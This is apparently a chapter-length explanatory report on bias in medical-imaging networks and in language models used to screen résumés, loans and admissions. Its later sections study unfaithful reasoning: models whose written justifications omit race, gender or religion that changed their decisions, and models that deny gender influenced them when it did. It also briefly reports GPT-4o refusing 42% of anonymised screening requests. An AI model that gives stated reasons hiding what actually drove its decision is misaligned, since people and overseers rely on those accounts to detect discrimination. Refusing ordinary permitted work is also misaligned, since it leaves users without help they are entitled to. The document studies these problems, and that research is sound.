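A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's answer, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights the heart in a chest X-ray, the network may be responding to the heart's size, the sharpness of its outline or the brightness of that part of the film. These possibilities would have very different implications for bias.

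A generated counterfactual image alters a patient's image in a way that changes the classifier's score, for example by showing the same chest with a larger heart. Searching for the smallest change in pixels, as one might with a borrower's inputs, does not work well because the change can be invisible to people. Selvaraju and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see to a picture of a dog and a cat, and the network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. Useful counterfactuals have to look like real images, so researchers train a second network to generate them.

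Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied this idea to chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the outside of the eye. The researchers, most of them at Google, worked in four stages:

1. They trained a classifier for each task and continued only if its AUC was above roughly 0.8, since a weak classifier has little to explain.
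2. They trained an image generator called StylEx to compress each image into a list of numbers and rebuild it. Training penalized the generator if the rebuilt image looked different from the original or if the classifier responded to it differently. This pushed the generator to keep the details that mattered to the classifier, however subtle.
3. Software raised and lowered one number at a time, rebuilt the image and recorded the classifier's new prediction. It ranked the numbers by how often they moved the prediction by more than 0.15, and discarded those that moved it in opposite directions.
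4. A panel looked at pairs of images with each leading attribute turned up and down. The panel included engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist, who was an ophthalmologist for eye images and a radiologist for X-rays. They named the change they saw and suggested why it might help the classifier.

The study covered eight tasks. Some had a known answer, such as detecting cataracts. Others were beyond what doctors can do with the same images, such as predicting a patient's race from an X-ray or sex from a retinal image. The method passed its basic checks by producing familiar signs, including types of cataract and an enlarged heart. It also showed differences between male and female retinas that researchers had not previously described.

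The method can expose flawed cues, as two results show. Underexposed chest X-rays made the classifier more likely to predict an abnormality, although exposure depends on how staff take the picture. In photographs of the eye, makeup made the classifier more likely to predict low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia. Anemia is more common in women, so makeup may have acted as a proxy for gender. A heat map would probably have highlighted the eyelids, and a doctor could easily have mistaken that for a medical sign, since doctors check the inner eyelid for paleness caused by anemia.

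The panel's explanations are hypotheses. The generator learns from the same images as the classifier, so if two features usually occur together, it may change both at once. The method also favors attributes that individually have a large effect, so it could miss a cue made up of many tiny differences. The cues for race in X-rays may be of this kind.

Newer generators produce more convincing pictures. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* used diffusion models, the technology behind many popular image generators, to alter retinal scans, and eye specialists could hardly tell the results from real scans. Specialists are therefore less likely to mistake a flaw introduced by the generator for a medical sign.

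### Do demographic cues lead to worse diagnoses?

A network may recognize race without using it to diagnose disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the connection between the two by training 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They froze each network and trained a probe to predict age, sex or race from its activations. The better the probe did, the more strongly the network encoded that characteristic.

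They compared this with gaps in underdiagnosis, meaning how much more often the network missed disease in one group than in another. The gaps reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks that encoded a characteristic more strongly also tended to have larger gaps:

| Network's task | Characteristic | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Identify X-rays with no disease | Age | 0.82 |
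| Identify X-rays with no disease | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Detect an enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Detect fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Detect a collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations do not prove that encoding causes the gaps, because some training settings might increase both. A stronger test is to remove the demographic information and see whether the gaps shrink. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) ran this test on two pretrained networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, by adjusting their activations to try to stop any linear probe from recovering age, sex or race.

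For patients under 40, the underdiagnosis gap relative to the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. Diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. But with BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest age group's to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no change. The experiment is fairly good evidence that encoded age contributes to the gaps, and weak evidence about race. The erasure was also incomplete, since a more flexible probe could still identify sex in RAD-DINO's activations with an AUC of 0.994.

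*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a leading chest X-ray model on five public datasets. The model underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients, and its gaps between demographic groups were consistently larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

### Gaps that come from the threshold

Some gaps come from the point at which a network's score counts as a positive result. In this invented example, the network flags scores of 50 or more, and everyone in group B scores 10 points higher than their counterpart in group A:

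| Group | Healthy patients' scores | Ill patients' scores | Healthy patients flagged | Ill patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| B | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The network ranks ill patients above healthy ones equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.96 in each. But the wrongful flag rate is twice as high in group B. Raising that group's threshold to 60 would make both error rates equal, without retraining the network. The network would then miss one ill patient in group B whom it now catches.

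In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) evaluated 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine pretrained networks and 13 possible findings. Within each of two US hospitals, none of the models had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But wrongful flag rates differed significantly between the groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 wrongful flags per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

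The same pattern appeared in models built on a network with random weights, so it does not depend on what a network learned in pretraining. Some real differences in AUC may have gone undetected, because at the first hospital a typical gap had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant. Yang and colleagues also measured errors at a shared threshold, so the threshold may account for some of the gaps they found.

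### Corrections and new hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested several ways to correct a network during training. Some gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Another, adversarial training, adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the first network's activations, while the first is trained to make those predictions fail. At the original hospital, the best corrections closed a 20-point gap in missed cases of enlarged heart between the youngest and oldest patients, with little loss of accuracy. But among networks that identify X-rays with no disease, those with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis tended to have larger differences between groups in how well predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes.

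The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals, much as Amsterdam's correction failed on new applicants. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic. In five, the networks with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the gaps at the original hospital and elsewhere had only a weak positive relationship. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information worked better, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Of the training methods they compared, adversarial training produced the smallest gaps elsewhere.

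Simpler changes to the images can also reduce how much a network encodes race. In *Drop the shortcuts*, randomly altering images during training made networks fairer and less able to detect race. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs. On images from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the diagnostic network's activations fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnostic AUC barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced the race AUC further, to 0.566, but cut diagnostic AUC to 0.696. Cropping had little effect on unequal performance. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at the other hospital and rose slightly at the original one.

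For a hospital with a finished model, the best-supported first step is to compare AUC and error rates by group on its own patients. If only the error rates differ, Lotfinia and colleagues advise examining each group's threshold before retraining, although they did not test this remedy. Using a different threshold for each race would make the decision depend directly on a protected attribute. Setting one for each X-ray view avoids this, and they cite a study in which it reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis. If AUC differs as well, a new threshold cannot fix the problem, and the developer needs better data or a different model. The hospital may be the first to run these checks on outside patients, since Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to do so.

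## Résumé screening by language models: stated reasons and internal corrections

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out reasons for their answers, unlike a network that only scores X-rays. But when an employer uses one to screen résumés, those reasons may not reveal its bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found racial gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, even though the models' written reasoning didn't mention race or gender. They then shrank the gaps by editing the models' activations. Karvonen is an independent researcher, and Marks works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, one of the systems they tested.

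### One résumé under different names

The experiment is a counterfactual test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the method to a 2004 study in which economists sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Karvonen and Marks took real résumés from information technology and gave each one to a model several times, changing only the name and pronouns. The model had to say whether to interview the candidate. The researchers measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates on the same résumés. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias:

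1. A reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
2. An emphatic warning not to discriminate either for or against historically disadvantaged groups.
3. A request to double-check for hidden assumptions, such as needless job requirements that exclude protected groups.
4. A long statement of principle, which warns that favoring any group replaces one bias with another.

Earlier studies had found that instructions like these removed bias when the prompts were short and generic. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include. They named a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and pasted in text about its culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also said that more than 200 people had applied for ten interview places and told the model to accept only about the top 10%.

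The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means that Black candidates or women did better.

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta's details added | Gender gap, Meta's details added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
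| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

No instruction was reliably the best. Mistral's racial gap was 4.1 points when it was warned against discrimination in either direction and 14.9 points when it was told to check for hidden assumptions. Gemini's gap was 10.8 points with the warning and 5.4 points with the instruction to check assumptions.

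The added details also made the models stricter. Mistral's overall interview rate fell from 87% to 40%, which leaves many more borderline cases where a name could change the decision. But strictness does not fully explain the racial gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed about 82% of candidates in both the simple test and the Meta test when given a different instruction in each, yet its racial gap was 1.4 points in the simple test and 7.5 points in the Meta test.

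Meta's text includes praise for diversity, so the researchers deleted every phrase on that subject and reran the commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size. Gaps in favor of Black and female candidates also appeared when the researchers used Palantir's details and a job in Texas.

Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to help at first, and Gemini's racial gap in the Meta test disappeared. Karvonen and Marks describe the bias as eliminated, though GPT-4o's gap still averaged about 4 points in their published data. When they added the top-10% rule, Gemini's gap returned to about 7 points.

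### Reasons that leave out race and gender

Whenever a model that wrote reasons showed a statistically significant gap, the researchers searched those reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any mention of race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks next tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, because earlier research had suggested that such models may give more faithful accounts of their reasoning. The model rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule, so they relaxed it to 20 interview places. Interview rates were then 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates and for women. On 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. None of the reasoning in those cases mentioned race or gender.

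One of the résumés describes an IT specialist with about 20 years' experience, much of it in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model's answer listed the government background and unpolished format as weaknesses but recommended interviewing her because of her experience, engineering degree and leadership. When the name was Todd Baker, the answer listed much the same strengths and weaknesses but concluded that he might fall short of the top tier. Each answer looks reasonable alone, so an employer would notice the problem only by comparing the two. That never happens in ordinary use, because each candidate applies under one name.

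Changing a name can tip a borderline decision in either direction, so the 63 reversals are not 63 proven cases of discrimination. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave different answers for the two candidates in 1,775 of 24,024 otherwise identical pairs. These reversals split almost evenly, with 904 favoring the Black candidate and 871 the White one. The evidence of bias in Claude 4 Sonnet is the gap in interview rates, which requires more reversals in one direction than the other.

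Karvonen and Marks think the nature of the task helps explain why models leave demographic factors out of their stated reasons. On a hard problem, a model may need its written steps to reach the answer, so the steps are more likely to reflect how it got there. A model can screen a résumé without written steps and easily find plausible reasons for either decision, so its justification can omit a factor that influenced its choice. They did not test this explanation directly, for example by varying the difficulty of the task. Training that discourages models from discussing race in hiring decisions could also cause the omission.

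The researchers looked inside some models for signs of unspoken demographic reasoning. When a model wrote out reasons, they found features related to race and gender more easily about 70% of the way through its layers than by working back from its final output. They call this only suggestive, because they had few models and could have run the analysis in many ways.

Other experiments have found similar omissions. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a small model that researchers trained to decide loan applications by a single attribute, such as nationality or gender. The model rarely mentioned that attribute in its reasoning. The researchers describe this work as incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* shows that the problem can also arise when researchers have not deliberately introduced a bias. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and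 whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks' correction changes the model's activations while it reads a résumé. At each layer of the network, the activations for a word or part of a word form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research had found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in this space. The correction for race has four steps:

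1. Run the model on invented texts about White and Black people, and average the activations for each group, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation (a measure of how much that number usually varies), and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Calculate how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
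4. When the model screens a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along u:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The product v · u is v's position along the direction. The researchers calculated a separate direction for gender and applied both corrections at every layer and every position in the text.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers. The White average is (8, 5), the Black average is (2, 1), and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The positions of the two averages along u are

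8 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 8.8

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

and the midpoint is 5.4. Now suppose that a résumé produces the activation (10.5, 2) under a White name and (7.5, −2) under a Black name. Their positions along u are 7.9 and 2.9, so each is 2.5 from the midpoint:

(10.5, 2) − 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9, 0)

(7.5, −2) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9, 0)

The two activations are now identical, and nothing the model calculates from them can differ between the candidates.

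Real activations rarely differ along exactly one direction. Even in this example, the group averages differ after the correction, at (5.96, 2.28) and (4.04, 3.72). They match along u but not at right angles to it, because dividing by the standard deviations tilts u away from the line between the averages. Karvonen and Marks kept the division because it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general ability.

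They chose the midpoint for a similar reason. A simpler correction sets the position along u to zero, which would move the White average by 8.8 instead of 3.4 in the example. When they tried this on the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

The method requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers applied it only to the four models with downloadable weights. An employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude over the internet cannot make this correction without the developer's help.

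### Remaining bias and costs

The next table shows the gaps in the Meta test before and after the correction, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |
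| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Averaged over four instructions, the remaining gaps are all below 2.5 points, but when asked to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points after the correction. The method also worked with General Motors' details and the top-10% rule, reducing racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than 1 point.

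The correction can also shift a model's overall interview rate, a drawback that the exam scores do not measure. In the Meta test, Gemma-3 12B selected 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates for interviews before the correction and 67% of both afterward. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but closing the gap did not require raising both rates, so the edit evidently made this model more lenient in general. Their explanation fits Mistral better, since its rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33% while its rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%. An employer would need to check how many people a corrected model accepts as well as whether it treats groups equally.

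Equal interview rates also do not prove that an edit has removed information about race or gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a related edit on the older model Llama 2 7B, adding a gender direction to the activations instead of moving them to a midpoint. The edit made words of the requested gender more likely in 92.6% of cases. Yet newly trained probes recovered the original gender from the edited activations with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. A more complex method lowered the probes' accuracy for gender to 63.3%, but it also lowered their accuracy for a person's profession by 6.7 percentage points.

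*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) recommends testing edits at a range of strengths and measuring both bias and accuracy at each, since stronger edits can reduce accuracy.

### Race implied by a college

Many employers remove names from applications, but other details can reveal a candidate's background. Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding membership in a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard University or Morehouse College) or had mostly White students (Georgetown University or Emory University). They matched the colleges by city and, roughly, by academic standing, and the prompts never stated a candidate's race.

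The four downloadable models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points when the prompt included Meta's details. After the correction, the gaps ranged from 1.0 point in favor of these candidates to 2.1 points against them.

A college can also suggest prestige or an academic specialty, so the original gaps might not have been about race. Karvonen and Marks' best evidence that the gaps were about race is that the correction worked even though they calculated its direction from separate texts that did not involve these colleges. This evidence is reasonable for Mistral but weaker for Gemma-3 12B, where the edit again raised interview rates for both groups.

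In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested subtler cues in Singapore. They made 4,000 versions of 100 résumés without names, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A model could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, while activities and hobbies revealed gender. Across 18 language models, résumés with cues for Chinese and White men generally did best, and those with cues for Malay and Indian candidates did worst.

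Some of these cues might be relevant to a job, as a robotics club could be for an engineer. But when the researchers tested four models with language as the only difference, the Chinese version still won most often in all four, even though none of the jobs required a particular language. Asking for a brief rationale slightly raised the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, though the gap fell in some models.

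### Results for 2026 models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and April 2026, using 24,024 pairs of candidates per model for race and twice as many for gender. The prompts gave the firm's name, job title and location for real entry-level openings. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning. The table shows a selection of the results, in percentage points:

| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
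|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 2.12, favoring White names | 1.92, favoring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | Not significant | 5.80, favoring women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 3.01, favoring Black names | 0.84, favoring women |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 1.04, favoring Black names | 0.63, favoring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 0.67, favoring Black names | 0.18, favoring women |
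| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.60, favoring Black names | 0.67, favoring women |

No model released after 2023 significantly favored White or male candidates. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected an old bias and then brought some models closer to neutral. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers had only one model from 2023 and did not compare models before and after such training.

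The gaps are in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found, but much smaller. The prompts were closer to their simple test, with no text about company culture and no top-10% rule, so GPT-5.4-mini's neutral result does not show how the model would behave with a longer prompt from a real employer.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and four older models on Japanese-style résumés. Résumés with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no significant difference, which supports Karvonen and Marks' doubts about such instructions.

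Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, but it also made the text of the male and female versions identical, so only random variation could have separated them. Real résumés would still contain cues like those in the Singapore study. GPT-4o also refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

Neither study repeated the internal correction or checked whether the models' reasons mentioned gender or race. Those findings still rest on the models that Karvonen and Marks tested in 2025.

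### Why other studies find the opposite bias

At the University of Washington, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. The models favored White names in 85.1% of tests and female names in only 11.1%. Black men fared worst, with the models favoring other groups over them in up to 100% of tests.

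Their models did not decide whom to interview. They were embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can search for similar texts. Wilson and Caliskan compared each résumé r with a job description d using cosine similarity:

similarity = (r · d) / (|r| |d|)

The researchers selected the résumés with the highest similarity and counted how many had names from each group. Developers train embedding models to place related texts close together and chat models to answer questions in ways people approve of. An embedding model may therefore retain associations between names and jobs that later training changes in a chat model. Confirming this would require testing both kinds of model on the same résumés and names.

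The 85.1% is the share of tests in which White names had a statistically significant advantage of any size, not a gap in interview rates. The choice of names also affected the results. In one set, the researchers chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black male names, to reflect the US population. They found that matching names by frequency in a different way could change which race came out ahead in most tests.

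The wording of a prompt can reverse the direction of a gender gap within a single chat model. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five older models write emails telling applicants whether they had the job. The prompt gave the applicant's first name and let the model decide the outcome. When the prompt did not mention qualifications, Mistral 7B accepted White women slightly more often than White men (77.3% vs. 76.5%). When the prompt called applicants "somewhat qualified," it accepted 42.9% of White women and 52.8% of White men. Across the five models, Hispanic men often had the lowest acceptance rates.

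Measured bias also depends on what the model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models separately whether to hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary to offer. The models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but most offered them less pay than men with the same résumé.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate, and stated the candidate's gender or race outright. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered scores for women, and phrases about "cultural fit" lowered scores for candidates who were not White. In the main gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, from roles such as patient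 care coordinator to roles such as regional director. The lower scores for women may partly reflect stereotypes about which jobs suit them. A question about suitability is more likely to bring out those stereotypes than a decision about whether to interview someone.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had either a male or a female name than when it had no name. A penalty for both genders does not by itself show a gender gap, so an auditor also needs to compare the named groups with each other.

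These differences matter when an employer combines several tools. An embedding model could favor White names when picking 100 résumés from thousands, and a chat model could then favor Black names when choosing ten people to interview. The final list might look balanced even though both steps treated candidates differently by race.

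## An automatic search for biases that models do not mention

The hand-designed résumé tests found bias by race and gender because the researchers had chosen in advance to test for it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this choice. One language model proposes factors that might affect decisions, and another edits cases to add or remove each factor. The search then reports the factors that change a tested model's decisions but seldom appear in its stated reasoning.

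The researchers call such a factor an unverbalized bias. They use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, even a legitimate one, so the term covers more than demographic bias. The search needs only black-box access.

### How the search works

1. Software sorts the cases, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 cases and proposes factors, with instructions for adding and removing each one. It does not see the tested model's answers.
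2. GPT-4.1-mini follows the instructions to write two versions of each case. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per factor from 1 to 5 on whether anything else relevant changed. A factor stays in the search only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
3. The tested model decides some unedited cases and writes out its reasoning. If more than 30% of its answers already cite a factor as a reason, the search drops that factor.
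4. The tested model decides both versions of about 200 cases. Where the two decisions differ, GPT-5-mini checks whether the reasoning cites the factor. The search drops factors cited in more than 30% of these reversals, tests the rest statistically, and repeats the step with more cases.

### The statistical test

Let b be the number of cases that the model approves only with the factor, and c the number that it approves only without it. McNemar's test uses the statistic

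(b − c)² / (b + c)

A factor is an unverbalized bias if b and c differ by more than chance would explain and if the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the b + c reversals.

Suppose that a model decides two versions of 2,000 loan applications:

| | Approved without the factor | Refused without the factor |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved with the factor** | 1,100 | 120 |
| **Refused with the factor** | 80 | 700 |

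The factor raises the approval rate from 59% to 61%. The test ignores the 1,800 applications with the same decision both times. If the factor had no effect, the other 200 should split about evenly, apart from chance. The statistic is

(120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 1,600 / 200 = 8

which gives a p-value of about 0.005. In other words, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 200 tries.

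That would be convincing if this were the only factor tested. But a search that tests 50 factors with no effect, each at a 5% limit, will produce 2.5 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the overall 5% by the number of factors. This lowers the limit to 0.001, so this factor fails. A split of 124 to 76 would pass, with a p-value of about 0.0007. The search would then report the factor if the reasoning cited it in no more than 60 of the 200 reversals.

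Testing after every round also makes false alarms more likely, so the limits are much stricter in early rounds. If the final limit is 0.001, a factor tested after half the cases needs a p-value below about 0.000003 to pass. The search also abandons factors that have almost no chance of passing later. Together, these two rules cut requests to the models by about a third.

### Results for seven models

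Arcuschin and colleagues used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks' study, along with 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They tested seven models released in 2025. The table shows how many models favored each characteristic without usually citing it, and by how many percentage points:

| Characteristic favored | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
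| Female | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | | 1 model, 3.7 | |
| Spanish fluency | 1 model, 4.0 | | |
| Good English | | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | |
| Formal writing | | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | |

A factor can have an effect even if its cell is empty. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but it did not count as unmentioned because it appeared as a factor in the reasoning 79% of the time.

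The gender and race effects are in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found. They are smaller than the largest gaps in that study, perhaps because every model here wrote out its reasoning, which also reduced the gaps in some of Karvonen and Marks' tests.

In one loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither answer cited religion. Across the dataset, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed.

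Another pair of applications described a janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude refused the loan when he was Caucasian, treating the income in its reasoning as a possible sign of fraud. It approved the loan when he was African American, describing the same income as strong. Over 1,490 applications, the approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for ethnic minority applicants. The published p-value implies roughly 120 reversed decisions in their favor and 30 against them.

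QwQ-32B accepted candidates for a technology job at Meta more often if they were fluent in Spanish, which the job did not require. To test whether other languages had the same effect, the researchers compared four languages on 200 résumés, using four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models were responding to an association between Spanish and ethnicity. But the evidence is weak, because the samples were small and the comparison did not include QwQ-32B.

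### How often the models did mention a factor

The reported biases are a small part of what the search tested. These are the outcomes for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Outcome | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as an unverbalized bias | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| No significant effect | 19 | 22 | 7 |
| Dropped because the model cited it on unedited cases | 19 | 68 | 63 |
| Dropped because the model cited it when decisions changed | 46 | 59 | 8 |
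| **Factors tested** | **90** | **152** | **79** |

Claude cited between 72% and 90% of the factors in its reasoning often enough for the search to drop them. The researchers also compared two Qwen models on loans, one trained to reason at length and one not. The search dropped 96 of the 99 factors that significantly affected the reasoning model's decisions, and 104 of 107 for the other model, because the models had cited them. Stated reasoning therefore reveals a good deal about what affects a model's decisions, though training a model to reason did not make its stated reasoning more revealing here.

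The 97% figure still makes the models look more transparent than they are, because a factor counts as mentioned even when a model cites it in only 31% of reversals. Many of the loan factors are also ordinary financial ones, such as income, that a model would be expected to discuss, so mentioning them is weak evidence that it would also mention race.

The search counts a factor as mentioned even when a model denies that it matters, so it would drop a factor that a model regularly dismissed, even if that factor was changing the model's decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race far more openly than the other models. For one race-related factor in admissions, it did so in 67.5% of its answers on unedited applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

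Such denials can be wrong. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, gave seven models dilemmas in which a man and a woman proposed different decisions, then swapped their genders. The models changed which decision they supported in 5.6% to 9.9% of cases, and in most of these they sided with the woman both before and after the swap. The prompt asked whether gender had influenced the choice, and the models often answered "No Influence" even when their decision had changed.

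### Stated and measured importance

Testing whether a model mentions a factor does not show how much weight the factor carries. Gillani and Baig (2026) measured that weight in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* They showed seven models sets of five invented family doctors and asked each model to pick one and give a reason in one or two sentences. They randomly varied each doctor's name, which signaled gender and ethnicity, along with the rating, the fee and six other details, and kept the specialty, board certification and distance the same. They could therefore trace differences in how often the models chose a doctor to individual details.

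Female names raised a doctor's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 20%. Compared with White names, Hispanic names raised it by 2.8 points, South Asian names by 2.9, and Black names by 1.3. The researchers calculated that a female name had the same effect as cutting the fee by $12.50.

To compare details, they divided the largest difference each one could make by the total for all details. Gender's largest difference was 2.5 points out of a total of about 83, or 3.0% of measured importance.

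| Detail | Share of measured importance | Share of written reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rating | 37.7% | 57–91%, depending on the model |
| Visit fee | 24.1% | 42–56% |
| Position in the list | 8.2% | 4% or less |
| Ethnicity | 3.5% | 0.03% or less |
| Gender | 3.0% | 0.03% or less |

The two columns measure different things, so their numbers would not necessarily match even for a faithful model. A two-sentence reason might also rarely have room for a detail with 3% of the weight. A better comparison would be how often the models mentioned a harmless detail of similar weight, such as telehealth (3.3%). Even so, with gender mentioned in at most one reason in about 3,300, a patient would have almost no chance of noticing its influence.

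Six of the seven models were small, and the seventh was GPT-4o-mini, so the figures may not hold for the assistants that most patients use. Names within the same group also had significantly different effects, so some of the measured effect may come from the particular names and not from gender or ethnicity. In a pilot with four newer Claude models, female names again did better, but each model was tested on only 50 sets of doctors.

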